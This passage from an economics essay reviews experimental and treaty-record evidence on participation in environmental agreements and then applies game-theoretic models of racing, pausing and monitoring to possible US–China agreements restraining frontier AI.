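The payoffs determine how much uncertainty an agreement can withstand. Suppose that in Milinski's game the risk is 90% and the target is equally likely to lie anywhere between €100 and €140. A player who gives €1 less than the safe share of about €23.30 saves €1 and loses about 40 cents on average, so every player would cut back. The players could agree to rule out the loss if they knew the target to within about €8, or 7%, either way. The margin in Barrett's example with 20 states is narrower, at 1.4%.

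In 2014, Barrett and Dannenberg found such a dividing line in the laboratory. Groups often avoided catastrophe when uncertainty about the threshold was small, but almost always failed when it was larger. Better science may therefore have little effect on cooperation until the remaining uncertainty is small enough, and then have a large effect.

### From students to states

These experiments can show whether people respond to incentives as a model assumes. They are less useful for predicting how many states will join a treaty, because governments face different circumstances from the students, some of which make joining more likely and others less likely.

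Students had time to learn, and over twenty rounds the groups in Amsterdam became much better at forming an organisation of all four members. Governments may negotiate a major treaty only once in a decade, and they cannot learn to avoid a catastrophe through repeated failures. The groups were also small, so everyone noticed when one person refused to join. Among nearly 200 states, the absence of one small country might not lead the others to give up.

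The coalition experiments also bound members to the required contribution, so they could not cheat. Like most of the models, the experiments address only the participation problem. States cannot be sure that other members will comply, and this doubt could make them less willing to join than the students were.

It is particularly uncertain whether governments would sacrifice their own gains to stop someone else from free riding. A student in Amsterdam gave up about 3 points by rejecting an organisation of three. A government that rejected a useful treaty might give up billions and would have to explain this to its voters, although they might also resent paying for other countries. Kosfeld and colleagues note that after the United States withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, Australia's environment minister doubted that the treaty could succeed without the United States. But other states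 went ahead, accepting a coalition with a very large free rider outside it, which many of the students would have rejected.

Language models can play the same games, and researchers can run thousands of groups while changing one rule at a time. This makes the models useful for finding flaws in an experiment's design before people take part. Their play is weaker evidence of how people behave, because a model may reproduce the results of well-known experiments from its training data, and it has no money or election to lose. It would be better evidence of the advice governments might get if they used these models to prepare for negotiations.

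## What treaty records show about participation

In the standard example, only three states cooperate, yet 151 states have joined the Montreal Protocol's original members since it took effect in 1989. Either the models are wrong about participation, or treaties with many members require little of them. Records of who joined, and when, help us choose between these explanations. But researchers still disagree, in large part because nobody can observe what each state would have done without the treaty.

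### Counting treaties and members

Many of the studies draw on the International Environmental Agreements (IEA) Database, which the political scientist Ronald Mitchell began at the University of Oregon in 2002 and which is now based at Université Laval in Canada. It contains more than 3,000 agreements, according to *What We Know (and Could Know) about International Environmental Agreements* (Mitchell, Andonova and colleagues, 2020). The University of Oregon's *International Environmental Agreements (IEA) Database Project* page lists more than 1,100 multilateral agreements, and the project's *IEA Database Version Release Notes* list 2,108 bilateral ones as of early 2017.

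The IEA Database Project's *International Environmental Agreements (IEAs) Defined* includes only agreements that governments intend as binding and whose main stated purpose is to manage human effects on nature. It leaves out declarations, codes of conduct and European Union directives. Protocols and amendments count separately, so the Convention on Biological Diversity and its three protocols are four agreements. A government can therefore add several treaties to its total while addressing only one problem.

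Membership totals also mean little unless we know how many states could have joined. Two states that share a river form a grand coalition if both sign a treaty on it, whereas twenty members would be a small coalition for a climate treaty. *The Participation Dilemma* (Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa, 2022) surveys the statistical research on ratification, the step by which a signed treaty becomes binding on a state. An earlier study by the same three economists identified which states were eligible to join each of 258 agreements. It found that high-income countries had ratified 57% of the agreements open to them, developing countries 43% and the least developed countries 36%. These rates are far below universal membership but far above three states out of nearly 200.

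### Long lists and light duties

Some large treaties require very little of their members. The International Plant Protection Convention had 81 members when the FAO reviewed it, and it mainly required each to set up a national office that could issue a standard plant health certificate. The North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911 had only four members but banned hunting seals at sea. Russia and the United States, where the seals bred, compensated Canada and Japan with a share of the harvest. If a member broke the rules and the four couldn't agree on a remedy, any of them could start the process of ending the treaty. The contrast fits the pessimistic view, although two hand-picked treaties can't establish a pattern.

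A treaty can also set demanding targets for a few members and none for the rest. The Kyoto Protocol required emissions cuts only from a listed group of industrial countries, so most of the governments that ratified it did not promise any cuts.

The Montreal Protocol is harder to explain this way, because nearly every country has joined it and, as Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman describe, it has effectively eliminated the use of ozone-depleting substances. The pessimists' answer is that industrial countries would have acted anyway. The FAO supported this answer with a 1988 estimate by the US Environmental Protection Agency that meeting the protocol's terms would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it $1,373 billion in benefits even if no other country acted.

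By the same estimate, the American benefit was $3,575 billion if the United States took part in the protocol, which was $2,202 billion more than if it acted alone. So the United States had a great deal to gain from other countries' restraint. The treaty added little only if those countries would also have acted without it, which a study of American costs and benefits can't show.

### Would countries have cut CFCs anyway?

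Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, examined the cuts that countries made in the late 1980s to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-depleting chemicals. If each country acts alone, richer ones should cut more, because they can afford more of the public good. National income and two measures of countries' preferences explained most of the variation in the cuts. Murdoch and Sandler concluded that countries had behaved as in a Nash equilibrium, each doing what was best for itself given what the others did. An earlier version, Sandler and Murdoch (1994), in *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, suggested that the treaty might be "more symbolic than a true instance of cooperation".

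This test can't easily separate the two explanations. Richer countries used more CFCs, so a cooperative treaty that required every country to cut by the same percentage would also produce larger absolute cuts in richer countries.

The data were a further problem. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, found that many of the emission figures were estimates used to fill gaps, and that these estimates overstated the cuts. The gap-filling method also seemed to have created a false link between income and cuts. When Wagner used the figures that countries had reported to the United Nations Environment Programme, the positive, linear relationship between the two disappeared. Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that policymakers at the time had to rely on the original figures. That may justify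 using those figures to describe what governments believed, but it leaves doubt about how much they cut emissions.

Another approach is to estimate what emissions would have been without a treaty. *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* does this from countries' behaviour in the years when each managed its CFCs alone, and concludes that the Montreal Protocol did have an effect. But those years may be a poor guide. Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund (2003), in *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol*, point out that countries expecting a treaty have a reason to raise production beforehand, since later cuts may be measured from that higher level. If countries did this, their production before the treaty was already partly a response to it, and the estimate would overstate the treaty's effect.

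So the claim that the Montreal Protocol merely recorded what countries would have done anyway is unproven, but the evidence that it did much more is also weaker than the treaty's reputation suggests.

### Whether one ratification discourages the next

In the standard example, a state gains 0.5 units by joining one other state, gains nothing by joining two and loses 1.5 by joining three. Beyond the first few members, each ratification should therefore make the next less likely. Economists call such decisions *strategic substitutes*, and call them *strategic complements* if each ratification makes the next more attractive.

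*Why cooperate? Public goods, economic power, and the Montreal Protocol* (Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg, 2003) tested whether countries deciding on ratification were free riding or following their trading partners. It modelled the chance that each of 89 countries had ratified by 1990, allowing that chance to depend on the decisions of the country's trading partners. The study rejected free riding as a motive for not ratifying. It also found little sign that countries were following their largest trading partners, and most seemed to decide independently.

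Ulrich Wagner, who had questioned the CFC data, reached a different conclusion in 2016, finding that each country's ratification of the Montreal Protocol strongly encouraged others to ratify. According to Bellelli and colleagues, his study modelled how long each country took to ratify instead of whether it had done so by a fixed date. On average, this influence shortened the time to ratification by 12%, or 208 days, and trade relationships seemed to matter most.

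The two results conflict less than they appear to. Beron and colleagues stopped counting three years after states adopted the protocol, before most countries had ratified it, so they could not have detected much of the later momentum. Wagner's finding is the better guide to how membership grew. It contradicts the standard example but supports the view that trade can win participation, because Montreal's ban on trade with outsiders cost those outsiders more as more countries joined. Wagner's finding concerns speed, though, and a country that ratified seven months sooner might have ratified eventually anyway.

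Other treaties give some support to the idea that trade restrictions encourage countries to join. In a 2002 study of six treaties and up to 175 countries, Eric Neumayer found that a country's imports and exports were related to participation only for three treaties that restrict trade, including the Montreal Protocol. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* examines 647 multilateral agreements concluded between 1945 and 2015. Each additional provision restricting trade was associated with about 15% more countries joining after the agreement took effect, while provisions that liberalised trade had no clear relationship with later membership. For example, Belize, Honduras and Panama joined the Atlantic tuna convention after its members restricted imports of tuna caught by non-members' ships.

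Neighbours also tend to ratify together. In the study of 258 agreements, a country's probability of ratifying rose by as much as 80% if all its neighbours had ratified. Simple free riding doesn't easily explain this. Imitation could, but so could the polluted sea, trading partners or pressure from a larger power that neighbours often share. Christina Schneider and Johannes Urpelainen found such pressure over the Cartagena Protocol on genetically modified organisms, which the European Union promoted and the United States opposed. The more a country depended on one of the two, the more closely its decision followed that power's position.

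### The hurdles at home

Treaty records show that ratification varies with domestic politics. Gabriele Spilker and Vally Koubi studied 220 treaties and 162 countries, and found that countries whose constitutions require more than a simple majority in parliament were less likely to ratify. This fits the idea that governments negotiate at two tables, one with other countries and one at home. Democracies ratify more often in every study that Bellelli and colleagues surveyed.

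The findings on lobbies fit the theory less closely. Countries with more environmental groups were more likely to ratify, in both the study of 258 agreements and an earlier study of Kyoto. Industrial lobbying had no statistically significant effect. In Marchiori and colleagues' model, a business lobby can enlarge or shrink the coalition, depending on when it makes its offers. These two effects might cancel out in practice, but the studies measure lobbying too crudely to tell. For instance, the number of environmental groups may partly reflect how much a country's citizens already care about the environment.

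### Depth against breadth

If large treaties are large because they ask for little, then more demanding treaties should have fewer members. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues tested this in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, using 211 environmental treaties and protocols open to every country. They recorded whether each text contained certain features, then compared the number of ratifications by 2006, allowing for how long each treaty had been open.

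| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | −30% |
| Monitoring | +6% (not statistically significant) |
| Enforcement | +6% (not statistically significant) |
| A procedure for settling disputes | +29% |
| Assistance for any member | +79% |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% |
| Deals with a global public good | −45% |

The first and last rows fit the free-riding models. The result for targets is fragile. It was small and statistically insignificant in Bernauer's earlier version of the study, and a 2012 study of 55 agreements by Justin Leinaweaver found that precise targets were associated with more ratifications. Leinaweaver also found more ratifications for treaties that needed a minimum number of members to take effect, as theorists of minimum participation clauses would expect.

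Bernauer and colleagues conclude that governments don't necessarily have to weaken a treaty to attract members. For monitoring and enforcement, that conclusion depends on whether the clauses have any force. The data record only whether each feature is present, so a clause that allows a committee to express regret counts the same as one that allows trade sanctions. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that states may ignore such clauses because they know the clauses are nominal.

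Assistance has the largest estimated effect, which supports the models in which payments increase participation. But treaties that offer assistance have about seven and a half times as many ratifications as treaties that don't, and the money is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Negotiators have most reason to offer assistance when they want every developing country to join, and they may also encourage those countries to join in other ways.

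Treaty records also have a selection problem that better coding of the texts would not solve. Negotiators can guess who will refuse to join, and they may weaken a treaty until enough governments accept it. If they can't find acceptable terms, there is no treaty to count. Even if every negotiation involved a steep trade-off between depth and breadth, the resulting treaties might show only a slight one.

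### Whether larger countries do more

A free-rider model also predicts how countries' carbon prices would compare if there were no treaty. A larger country keeps more of the benefit of its own restraint, so if countries are otherwise alike, each country's carbon price should be proportional to its population. The American price should then be about 33 times Sweden's, and a coalition of the largest countries would widen that gap. In 2020, however, the average price across all emissions was $0.73 per ton in the United States and $67.40 in Sweden, according to the data that Schmidt and colleagues used.

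A larger sample showed no sign of the predicted effect either. Across 195 countries, the carbon price was $0.22 lower for each additional percentage point of the world's population that a country had, a difference that chance could easily explain. The result was much the same without China and India, within Europe, and among the 40 countries that had a carbon price. Controlling for income, dependence on fossil fuels and expected climate damage made no important difference.

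This is the clearest failure of a free-rider prediction in the data, though carbon prices are an imperfect measure of restraint. They leave out regulation and subsidies, which some large countries rely on heavily. Many of the smaller countries with high prices belong to the European Union's emissions trading system, so they did not set their prices independently.

If every government sought the good of the whole world, population would also have no effect, but every country would set the same high price. In fact, about four fifths of countries had no price. Domestic obstacles are a more plausible explanation. Schmidt and colleagues cite a survey of experts from the United Nations climate talks and scientific panel, who ranked opposition from special interests as the most important obstacle to climate policy. The experts were less likely to rate free riding as very important than most other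 obstacles.

### Whether members change what they do

A treaty that every state joins still achieves nothing if its members carry on as before. The simplest test, comparing members' emissions with outsiders', can mislead because states choose which treaties to join. A government that already plans to close its coal plants loses little by signing a treaty on sulphur. If such governments join and others stay out, members' emissions will fall faster even if the treaty has no effect.

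In the Helsinki Protocol of 1985, European states promised to cut sulphur emissions by 30% from 1980 levels. Most signatories had already met the target or were well on the way when they adopted it. Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005), in *Assessing the effectiveness of international environmental agreements*, did not find that the protocol led to larger cuts than countries would have made without it. Espen Bratberg and colleagues (2005) did find that a similar protocol on nitrogen oxides led to larger cuts.

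The factors that lead a state to join a treaty can also differ from those that lead it to cut emissions. Murdoch, Sandler and Vijverberg (2003), in *The participation decision versus the level of participation in an environmental treaty*, modelled joining and cutting as two decisions by 25 European countries under the Helsinki Protocol, and found that the same factor could influence each very differently. A study that counts only ratifications can therefore mislead us about why states cut emissions.

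Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr estimated that the Kyoto Protocol reduced exports from countries with emissions targets by about 10%. A treaty that required nothing should not have reduced exports. Bellelli and colleagues suspect the estimate is too high, because Chinese and Indian exports were growing very quickly in the same years.

The broadest evidence comes from a review of 224 studies that Steven Hoffman and colleagues published in *PNAS* in 2022, covering treaties on subjects from human rights to trade. They concluded that treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects, except in trade and finance. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice they found with the potential to make treaties in other fields more effective. The review gives some support to the pessimists' claim that wide membership often achieves little, but it doesn't show that free riding is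 the reason, because weak administration or domestic opposition could produce the same result.

### The prediction nobody has tested

To test whether coalitions shrink as the gains from cooperation grow, researchers would need to estimate those gains for many treaties, including ones that governments tried and failed to negotiate. That requires knowing how much each state would have restrained itself alone and how much all of them would have done under full cooperation, and none of these studies has such figures. The closest evidence is Bernauer and colleagues' finding that treaties on global public goods attract 45% fewer ratifications than treaties on domestic matters such as wildlife habitats, but the gains from cooperation might be large or small in either group.

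## What the models predict for agreements to restrain frontier AI

An agreement to restrain frontier AI might need very few members. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* treats the race to superintelligence as a contest between two states, because so few have the computing power and talent to compete. The pessimistic models predict coalitions of about that size. The United States and China could together stop much of the work that advances frontier AI, whereas two states could do little about most shared problems. It is less clear whether they would keep to such an agreement, because each might gain power over the other by secretly breaking it.

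### Proposals and talks so far

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, which had 1,386 signatories by September. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that the statement urged the US government to support international work on the tools needed to slow frontier AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, then argued for slowing AI until safety research and institutions could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies voiced support. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

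MIRI's Technical Governance Team wants a coalition led by the United States and China to limit the computing power used to train AI, ban research that brings superintelligence closer, and track AI chips to detect cheating. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) examines a similar plan from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that plan, the two states agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI matches the top human experts, and resume in 2040.

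The two governments have agreed to much less. In September 2026 they promised to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as The Korea Times reported in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Their "Super Intelligence Dialogue" was due to meet by November, according to Berkowitz. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, expected the two sides to share testing methods in Shenzhen and set up direct alerts about serious incidents, as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

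Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions neither a session of the dialogue nor a working alert channel. Two days before the summit, public statements had not explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The two leaders were expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

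None of these promises limits the AI that either state may develop. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump used the Shenzhen meeting to oppose global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. Three days before the meeting, the United States had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The talks therefore offer little evidence about whether the two states could sustain an agreement that required real sacrifice.

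### How bad a catastrophe must be before rivals pause

In the model from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, each of two states either races or pauses. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, which is a catastrophe for both states. A state that pauses and still wins always wins safely. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. A catastrophe is worth −C to each state, so if C is 2, a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

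If two equally capable states both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win and expects a payoff of 0.5. In one of the paper's cases, a state that races while its rival pauses wins 82% of the time and expects 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which is more than 0.5 if C is below 1.6. If the rival is already racing, a state that pauses alone cuts its chance of winning from 50% to 18%, and it prefers to pause only if C is above 8.9.

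The table applies the paper's formulas to states with different leads. The first column gives the leader's chance of winning if both states race or both pause, and the other columns give the values of C that produce each outcome.

| Leader's chance of winning | Both race | Either both race or both pause | Leader pauses, rival races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | – | Above 8.9 |
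| 73% | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | – | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | Below 1.4 | – | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

The paper calls these four outcomes preemption, trust, subversion and safe harmony. Subversion arises because a strong leader expects to win even if it is careful, while the state behind is unlikely to win unless it races.

By the paper's own formulas, a mutual pause becomes possible at a lower C when the two states are equal than when one has a modest lead. The paper describes racing as most tempting when the states are evenly matched, but that is true only for the leader. The state behind is harder to persuade to pause, and its temptation to race grows with the gap. Equal states do face a wider range of C in which the outcome depends on trust.

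If the loser keeps 0.3 of the value of a safe win, equal states can both pause once C reaches 0.8 instead of 1.6. Greater uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence lowers that threshold by about as much, because cutting corners then does less to secure victory. If the risk were 5% instead of the assumed 15%, a mutual pause between equal states would require a C of 2.9.

These thresholds seem low if catastrophe means human extinction, but governments act on their own estimates. The paper argues that governments are growing more concerned, citing opinion polls, scientists' warnings and the AI safety summit that Britain hosted in 2023. This evidence shows that people are worried, but it can't show that either government puts C above 1.6. Sceptics at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, warn that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage.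 The model largely supports them when the two countries are equals, because a unilateral pause then requires a far higher C than a mutual one.

A "pause" in this model also differs from the halt that MIRI proposes, because even if both states pause, one of them eventually builds superintelligence safely and wins the prize. The lagging state races largely because it expects the other to win if both pause. An agreement that froze both states' positions could give it more reason to join.

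### When rivals can pace each other

Models in which each side chooses once between racing and pausing leave out the chance to watch a rival and respond. Fudenberg and Koh allow for this in a model of two firms that can change their speed at any time. They think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

In their model, safety research advances at a steady speed, slower than that of a racing firm. The firms face no danger while the more advanced one stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that limit, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen at any moment. The firms are *pacing* if they advance exactly as fast as safety research.

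Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. Let g be the speed of safety research as a share of a racing firm's speed. If the risk is constant beyond the safe limit, at λ a year, the results are:

- if λ is below **(1 − g)(α − β)**, racing can last but pacing cannot
- if λ is between that level and **(1 − g)α**, either can last
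- if λ is above **(1 − g)α**, pacing can last but universal racing cannot

Suppose a year's racing raises a firm's own profits by 40% and lowers its rival's by 30%, and safety research moves half as fast as a racing firm. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10% a year. If both keep pace with safety research, their profits grow by 5%. Pacing gives up 5 percentage points of growth a year, which isn't worthwhile if the risk it avoids is smaller than that.

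If the risk is above 20% a year, universal racing is no longer stable, because a firm that is slightly ahead would gain by slowing for a while, even against a rival that never slows. Between 5% and 20%, both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring that about alone. Each paces if it expects the other to pace, and races otherwise.

Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If safety research moved at three quarters of a racing firm's speed, the cutoffs would fall to 2.5% and 10%, because the firms would give up less by pacing. Stronger rivalry also lowers the first cutoff, because the more one firm's progress comes at the other's expense, the less the two firms gain when both race.

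All of this assumes that each firm can see what the other has built. In practice, firms use their best models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore consider a version in which a rival's progress stays hidden for a fixed time. A firm that breaks the agreement can use that time to build a lead, which it keeps even after its rival starts racing too.

The table shows how long progress can remain hidden in the example before pacing fails, if firms discount future profits at 20% a year.

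| Annual risk beyond the safe limit | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 4% | Never possible |
| 6% | 5 months |
| 8% | 16 months |
| 10% | 28 months |

When the risk is 6%, an agreement would fail if firms hid their progress for half a year. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working within the firms could shorten how long progress stays hidden.

For risks in this range, the result depends on the severe threat that a firm will race forever if it discovers a breach. Barrett rejected this "grim" strategy for environmental treaties because the punishers would rather forgive, and the two firms might also prefer to make a new agreement. But the only harm from a disaster in the model is lost profits, and a government that also cared about its citizens' lives would have more reason to pace.

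### How long monitoring can protect a pause

States could shorten the delay by inspecting each other's data centres, but inspection costs money and may miss a breach. Gan asks how much monitoring a pause would need and whether both states would pay for it.

In Gan's example, each state gets 2.5 before monitoring costs if both pause and 1 if both race. A state that advances in secret gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond in time, while the rival gets 0.6. If the rival finds out in time, it starts racing again and both get 1. Compared with pausing, a state that cheats gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails, so a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating.

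How much monitoring this takes depends on how quickly a cheater could overtake. Gan assumes that the follower is six months behind and would need twelve months to catch a leader that had stopped. Inspectors then have twelve months to find a breach, and the monitoring is sufficient if it finds one every 31 months on average. If the follower could catch up faster, inspectors would need to find breaches faster too. In the example, if catching up took less than 6.9 months, both states would rather race than pay for the monitoring required.

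Even if both states comply, the time a follower would need to catch up by cheating shrinks during the pause, because both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A follower that began to cheat a year into the pause would need 8.6 months to catch up, and one that began after two years would need 5.7. The agreement therefore stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, even though the visible gap between the states has not changed.

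| Change to the example | Agreement can last until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| The leader needs two months to restart | Month 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| The states are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | Month 12.4 |
| The states are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | Never possible |

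Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the dates aren't forecasts, and the direction of the effects is more informative. A five-year pause like the one in the AI Futures Project's plan would probably require much cheaper monitoring or larger gains from cooperation. Stopping the growth of computing power would also help, because that growth shortens the time to catch up in Gan's equations. This favours treaties that limit chips as well as research.

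Deterrence would also be far from certain. At the minimum level of monitoring, a state that cheated would succeed 68% of the time. To catch nine cheaters in ten, the states would need six times that much monitoring at the start of the pause, which is more than three times what they would be willing to pay for.

The threat to resume racing must also be credible. Under the AI Futures Project's estimate of the danger, a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. A leader that caught its rival cheating would then rather stay paused and fall behind than race, so at first no amount of monitoring can deter the rival. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race survivable, and the agreement can work from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the danger is much smaller, the threat is credible from the start, but the states gain too little from a pause to make monitoring worthwhile. In Barrett's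 models too, the threat to abandon cooperation is least credible where cooperation matters most.

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections that reveal enough to assure a rival of compliance can also expose a state's secrets and weaken its security. If the United States thought Chinese inspectors would learn how to build better models, or how to attack American data centres, it might refuse even very cheap monitoring.

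### Helping the state that is behind

A leader might also give the other state a better reason to stop. In 2022 Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager proposed that leaders share knowledge with laggards that agree not to race. They compared this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states use nuclear power while checking that they don't build weapons.

Whether this works depends on what the leader shares. In the two-state model where the leader would win 88% of the time, the state behind pauses only if C is at least 3.6. If the leader could credibly promise that state half the value of a safe win, the threshold would fall to 1.3. But the leader would have to keep this promise after winning, when the other state might no longer be able to punish it for breaking it.

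Sharing the ability to build advanced AI is riskier. If sharing made the states equal, a mutual pause would become possible at a C of 1.6, but the threshold above which the leader would pause alone would rise from 1.4 to 8.9. A lack of mutual trust would then replace the laggard as the obstacle to a pause.

Safety research is a better candidate for sharing. Gan considers a verified agreement that commits both states to do the same amount of safety research during the pause. This makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable, which extends the agreement from month 18.9 to month 25.5. The estimate assumes that safety research doesn't help the follower build more capable AI. Some of it probably would, since methods for making a system follow instructions also make it more useful.

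An agreement is easiest to sustain when the leader is well ahead but the follower still expects a fair share of future power. A longer technical lead gives inspectors more time to catch a cheater. But if the leader also expects to win a larger share of power in a race, the follower gains less by cooperating. When Gan raises that share from 50% to 55%, the follower becomes more tempted to cheat, because its payoff from compliance falls while its payoff from a successful breach stays the same. The agreement then lasts only until month 10.8.

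### From two states to five

Two-player models may describe the present, but more states could become able to build frontier AI. Suppose five can, and consider Barrett's yes-or-no model with b = 1 and c = 1.5. Two states restrain themselves and gain 0.5 each, while the other three race and gain 2 each. The total gain is 7, or 40% of the 17.5 they would gain if all five restrained themselves. With a hundred capable states, two would still restrain themselves, but the total would be only 2% of the gain from full restraint. Having fewer capable states therefore doesn't make the coalition larger, but it does increase the share of the possible gain that a small coalition achieves.

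If a single racer defeats the purpose, as in a weakest-link problem, restraint by two, three or four states costs each of them 1.5 and achieves nothing. If all five restrain themselves, each gains 3.5, and a state that left would lose that gain. Two outcomes are therefore stable: all five states join, or none do. If each state thinks the others will decide independently, it will join only if it believes each of the other four is at least 74% likely to join. With only one other state, 30% would be enough.

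Neither version includes the advantage that a racer gains over its rivals. Suppose that each state that races takes an amount x from each state that doesn't, and that restraint otherwise adds up as before. The coalition still restrains itself only if its members gain by doing so, which gives these results for five states:

| Amount taken from each restrained state (x) | Stable coalition | Each member gets | Each racer outside gets | A member's gain from cheating in secret |
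|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.5 | 8 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 3.5 | – | 12.5 |

Rivalry enlarges the coalition because it makes the threat of collapse credible. When a state leaves a climate treaty, the others usually do better by keeping the treaty going. But when x is 3, four restrained states would lose more to a single racer than they gained from their own restraint. They would start racing too, so a state that openly left the agreement would gain nothing.

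The last column shows what a state would gain by leaving in secret, while the others still think it is complying. This gain rises from 0.5 to 12.5 as rivalry grows. In environmental models, the main obstacle is free riding by states that stay out, and compliance comes second. Strong rivalry would reverse that order for AI. Each leading state would readily join if the others had joined, but would be hard to convince that the others were complying.

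This example depends on quick detection. Governments can estimate a country's carbon emissions from the fuel it burns, and a year of unnoticed cheating does little to the climate. But a secret AI project can look much like any other use of a data centre, and in Gan's example a year is long enough for a follower to overtake. If the other four states learned of a breach only after the racer had a decisive lead, their threat to resume racing would come too late.

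More states would also make violations harder to monitor. Two states only have to inspect each other, but five would need twenty inspection relationships, with each state inspecting four others, unless they created a common inspectorate. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* also predicts that additional players would make a moratorium harder to sustain, though its model has only two.

### How fast outsiders follow

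The number of capable states depends partly on how easily a state can learn from the leaders. In Gan's example, the follower gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader and 19% from its own research. Gan derives these figures from an assumed lag and catch-up time, both of which are judgements by the AI Futures Project.

When the leader stops, it produces no new ideas for the follower to copy, so the follower slows as it approaches the leader's level. This is the reverse of carbon leakage, because restraint by the leaders of an AI race can slow outsiders that depend on their ideas. But restraint doesn't stop these outsiders, and a state that does most of its own research slows very little. If the same follower made all its progress independently, with as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months.

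Open-weight models make it easier to catch up with leading developers. When a developer publishes a model's *weights*, the numbers that the model learned in training, anyone with suitable chips can run and adapt it. American, Chinese and French developers have all done this. A treaty that capped capability but allowed publication would let states outside the coalition start from whatever level its members had reached. That would bring them close to the cap, and any of them with enough chips could try to go beyond it.

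Gan's simulations suggest that slowing the spread of ideas would delay the follower more than slowing the growth of its research capacity. Halving the rate at which ideas spread adds 2.9 months to the follower's catch-up time, while halving the growth of its research capacity adds 1.3 months. If the leader uses the extra time for a longer pause, the risk of catastrophe falls from 29% to 18% in the first case and to 24% in the second. Gan doesn't compare the costs of the two policies, and secrecy about algorithms may be harder to enforce than export controls on chips.

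Access to chips may still limit how many states can build frontier AI. Bessent told an interviewer after the Shenzhen summit that China was "probably many years behind" in making its own, AsiaOne reported. He was defending American export controls, so this is weak evidence of how large the gap is. He also said China had ordered few of the chips the United States would still sell it, because it was trying to build its own supply. If China succeeds, the United States will have less control over who can race.

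Restraint at home can raise the global risk if a rival keeps racing. Gan simulates a rule that slows the leader whenever its monthly risk reaches a ceiling. The rule cuts the risk posed by the leader's own AI from 75% to 65%, but raises the global risk from 80% to 97%. It slows the leader most near the end, when AI is most dangerous, which gives a less careful follower time to catch up. A rule that instead fixes 5% of the leader's computing power for research and 25% for safety lowers the global risk to 41%. So a government acting alone needs to consider when to slow down as well as by how much.

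The benefit of a pause also depends on what happens after it ends. A two-year mutual pause cuts the global risk to 7% if the first state to finish can end the danger everywhere, perhaps by stopping all other dangerous projects. If the second state instead continues its own, less careful project, the risk is 79%. Most of the benefit in the first case comes from assuming that the winner can control everyone else.

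### Coercing states that stay out

MIRI's proposed coalition would rely partly on coercion, from trade restrictions to sabotage. In the climate models' terms, access to chips is a linked benefit. Because so few firms supply the most advanced chips, the coalition could withhold them more easily than ban all trade.

This threat works only if carrying it out depends on what the outsider does. The new US restrictions on sales to China include no offer to restore access in return for restraint, so they may slow China down without giving it a reason to hold back. They might even make an agreement harder to reach, because in the two-state model a laggard that falls further behind has more reason to race.

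Refusing to sell chips also costs the supplier money and encourages customers to find substitutes. This would be less of a problem for a coalition that included China as well as the United States and its allies, because a small outsider would have few other places to buy chips. The danger would come from states that had already stockpiled chips, or from a member that secretly supplied chips to outsiders.

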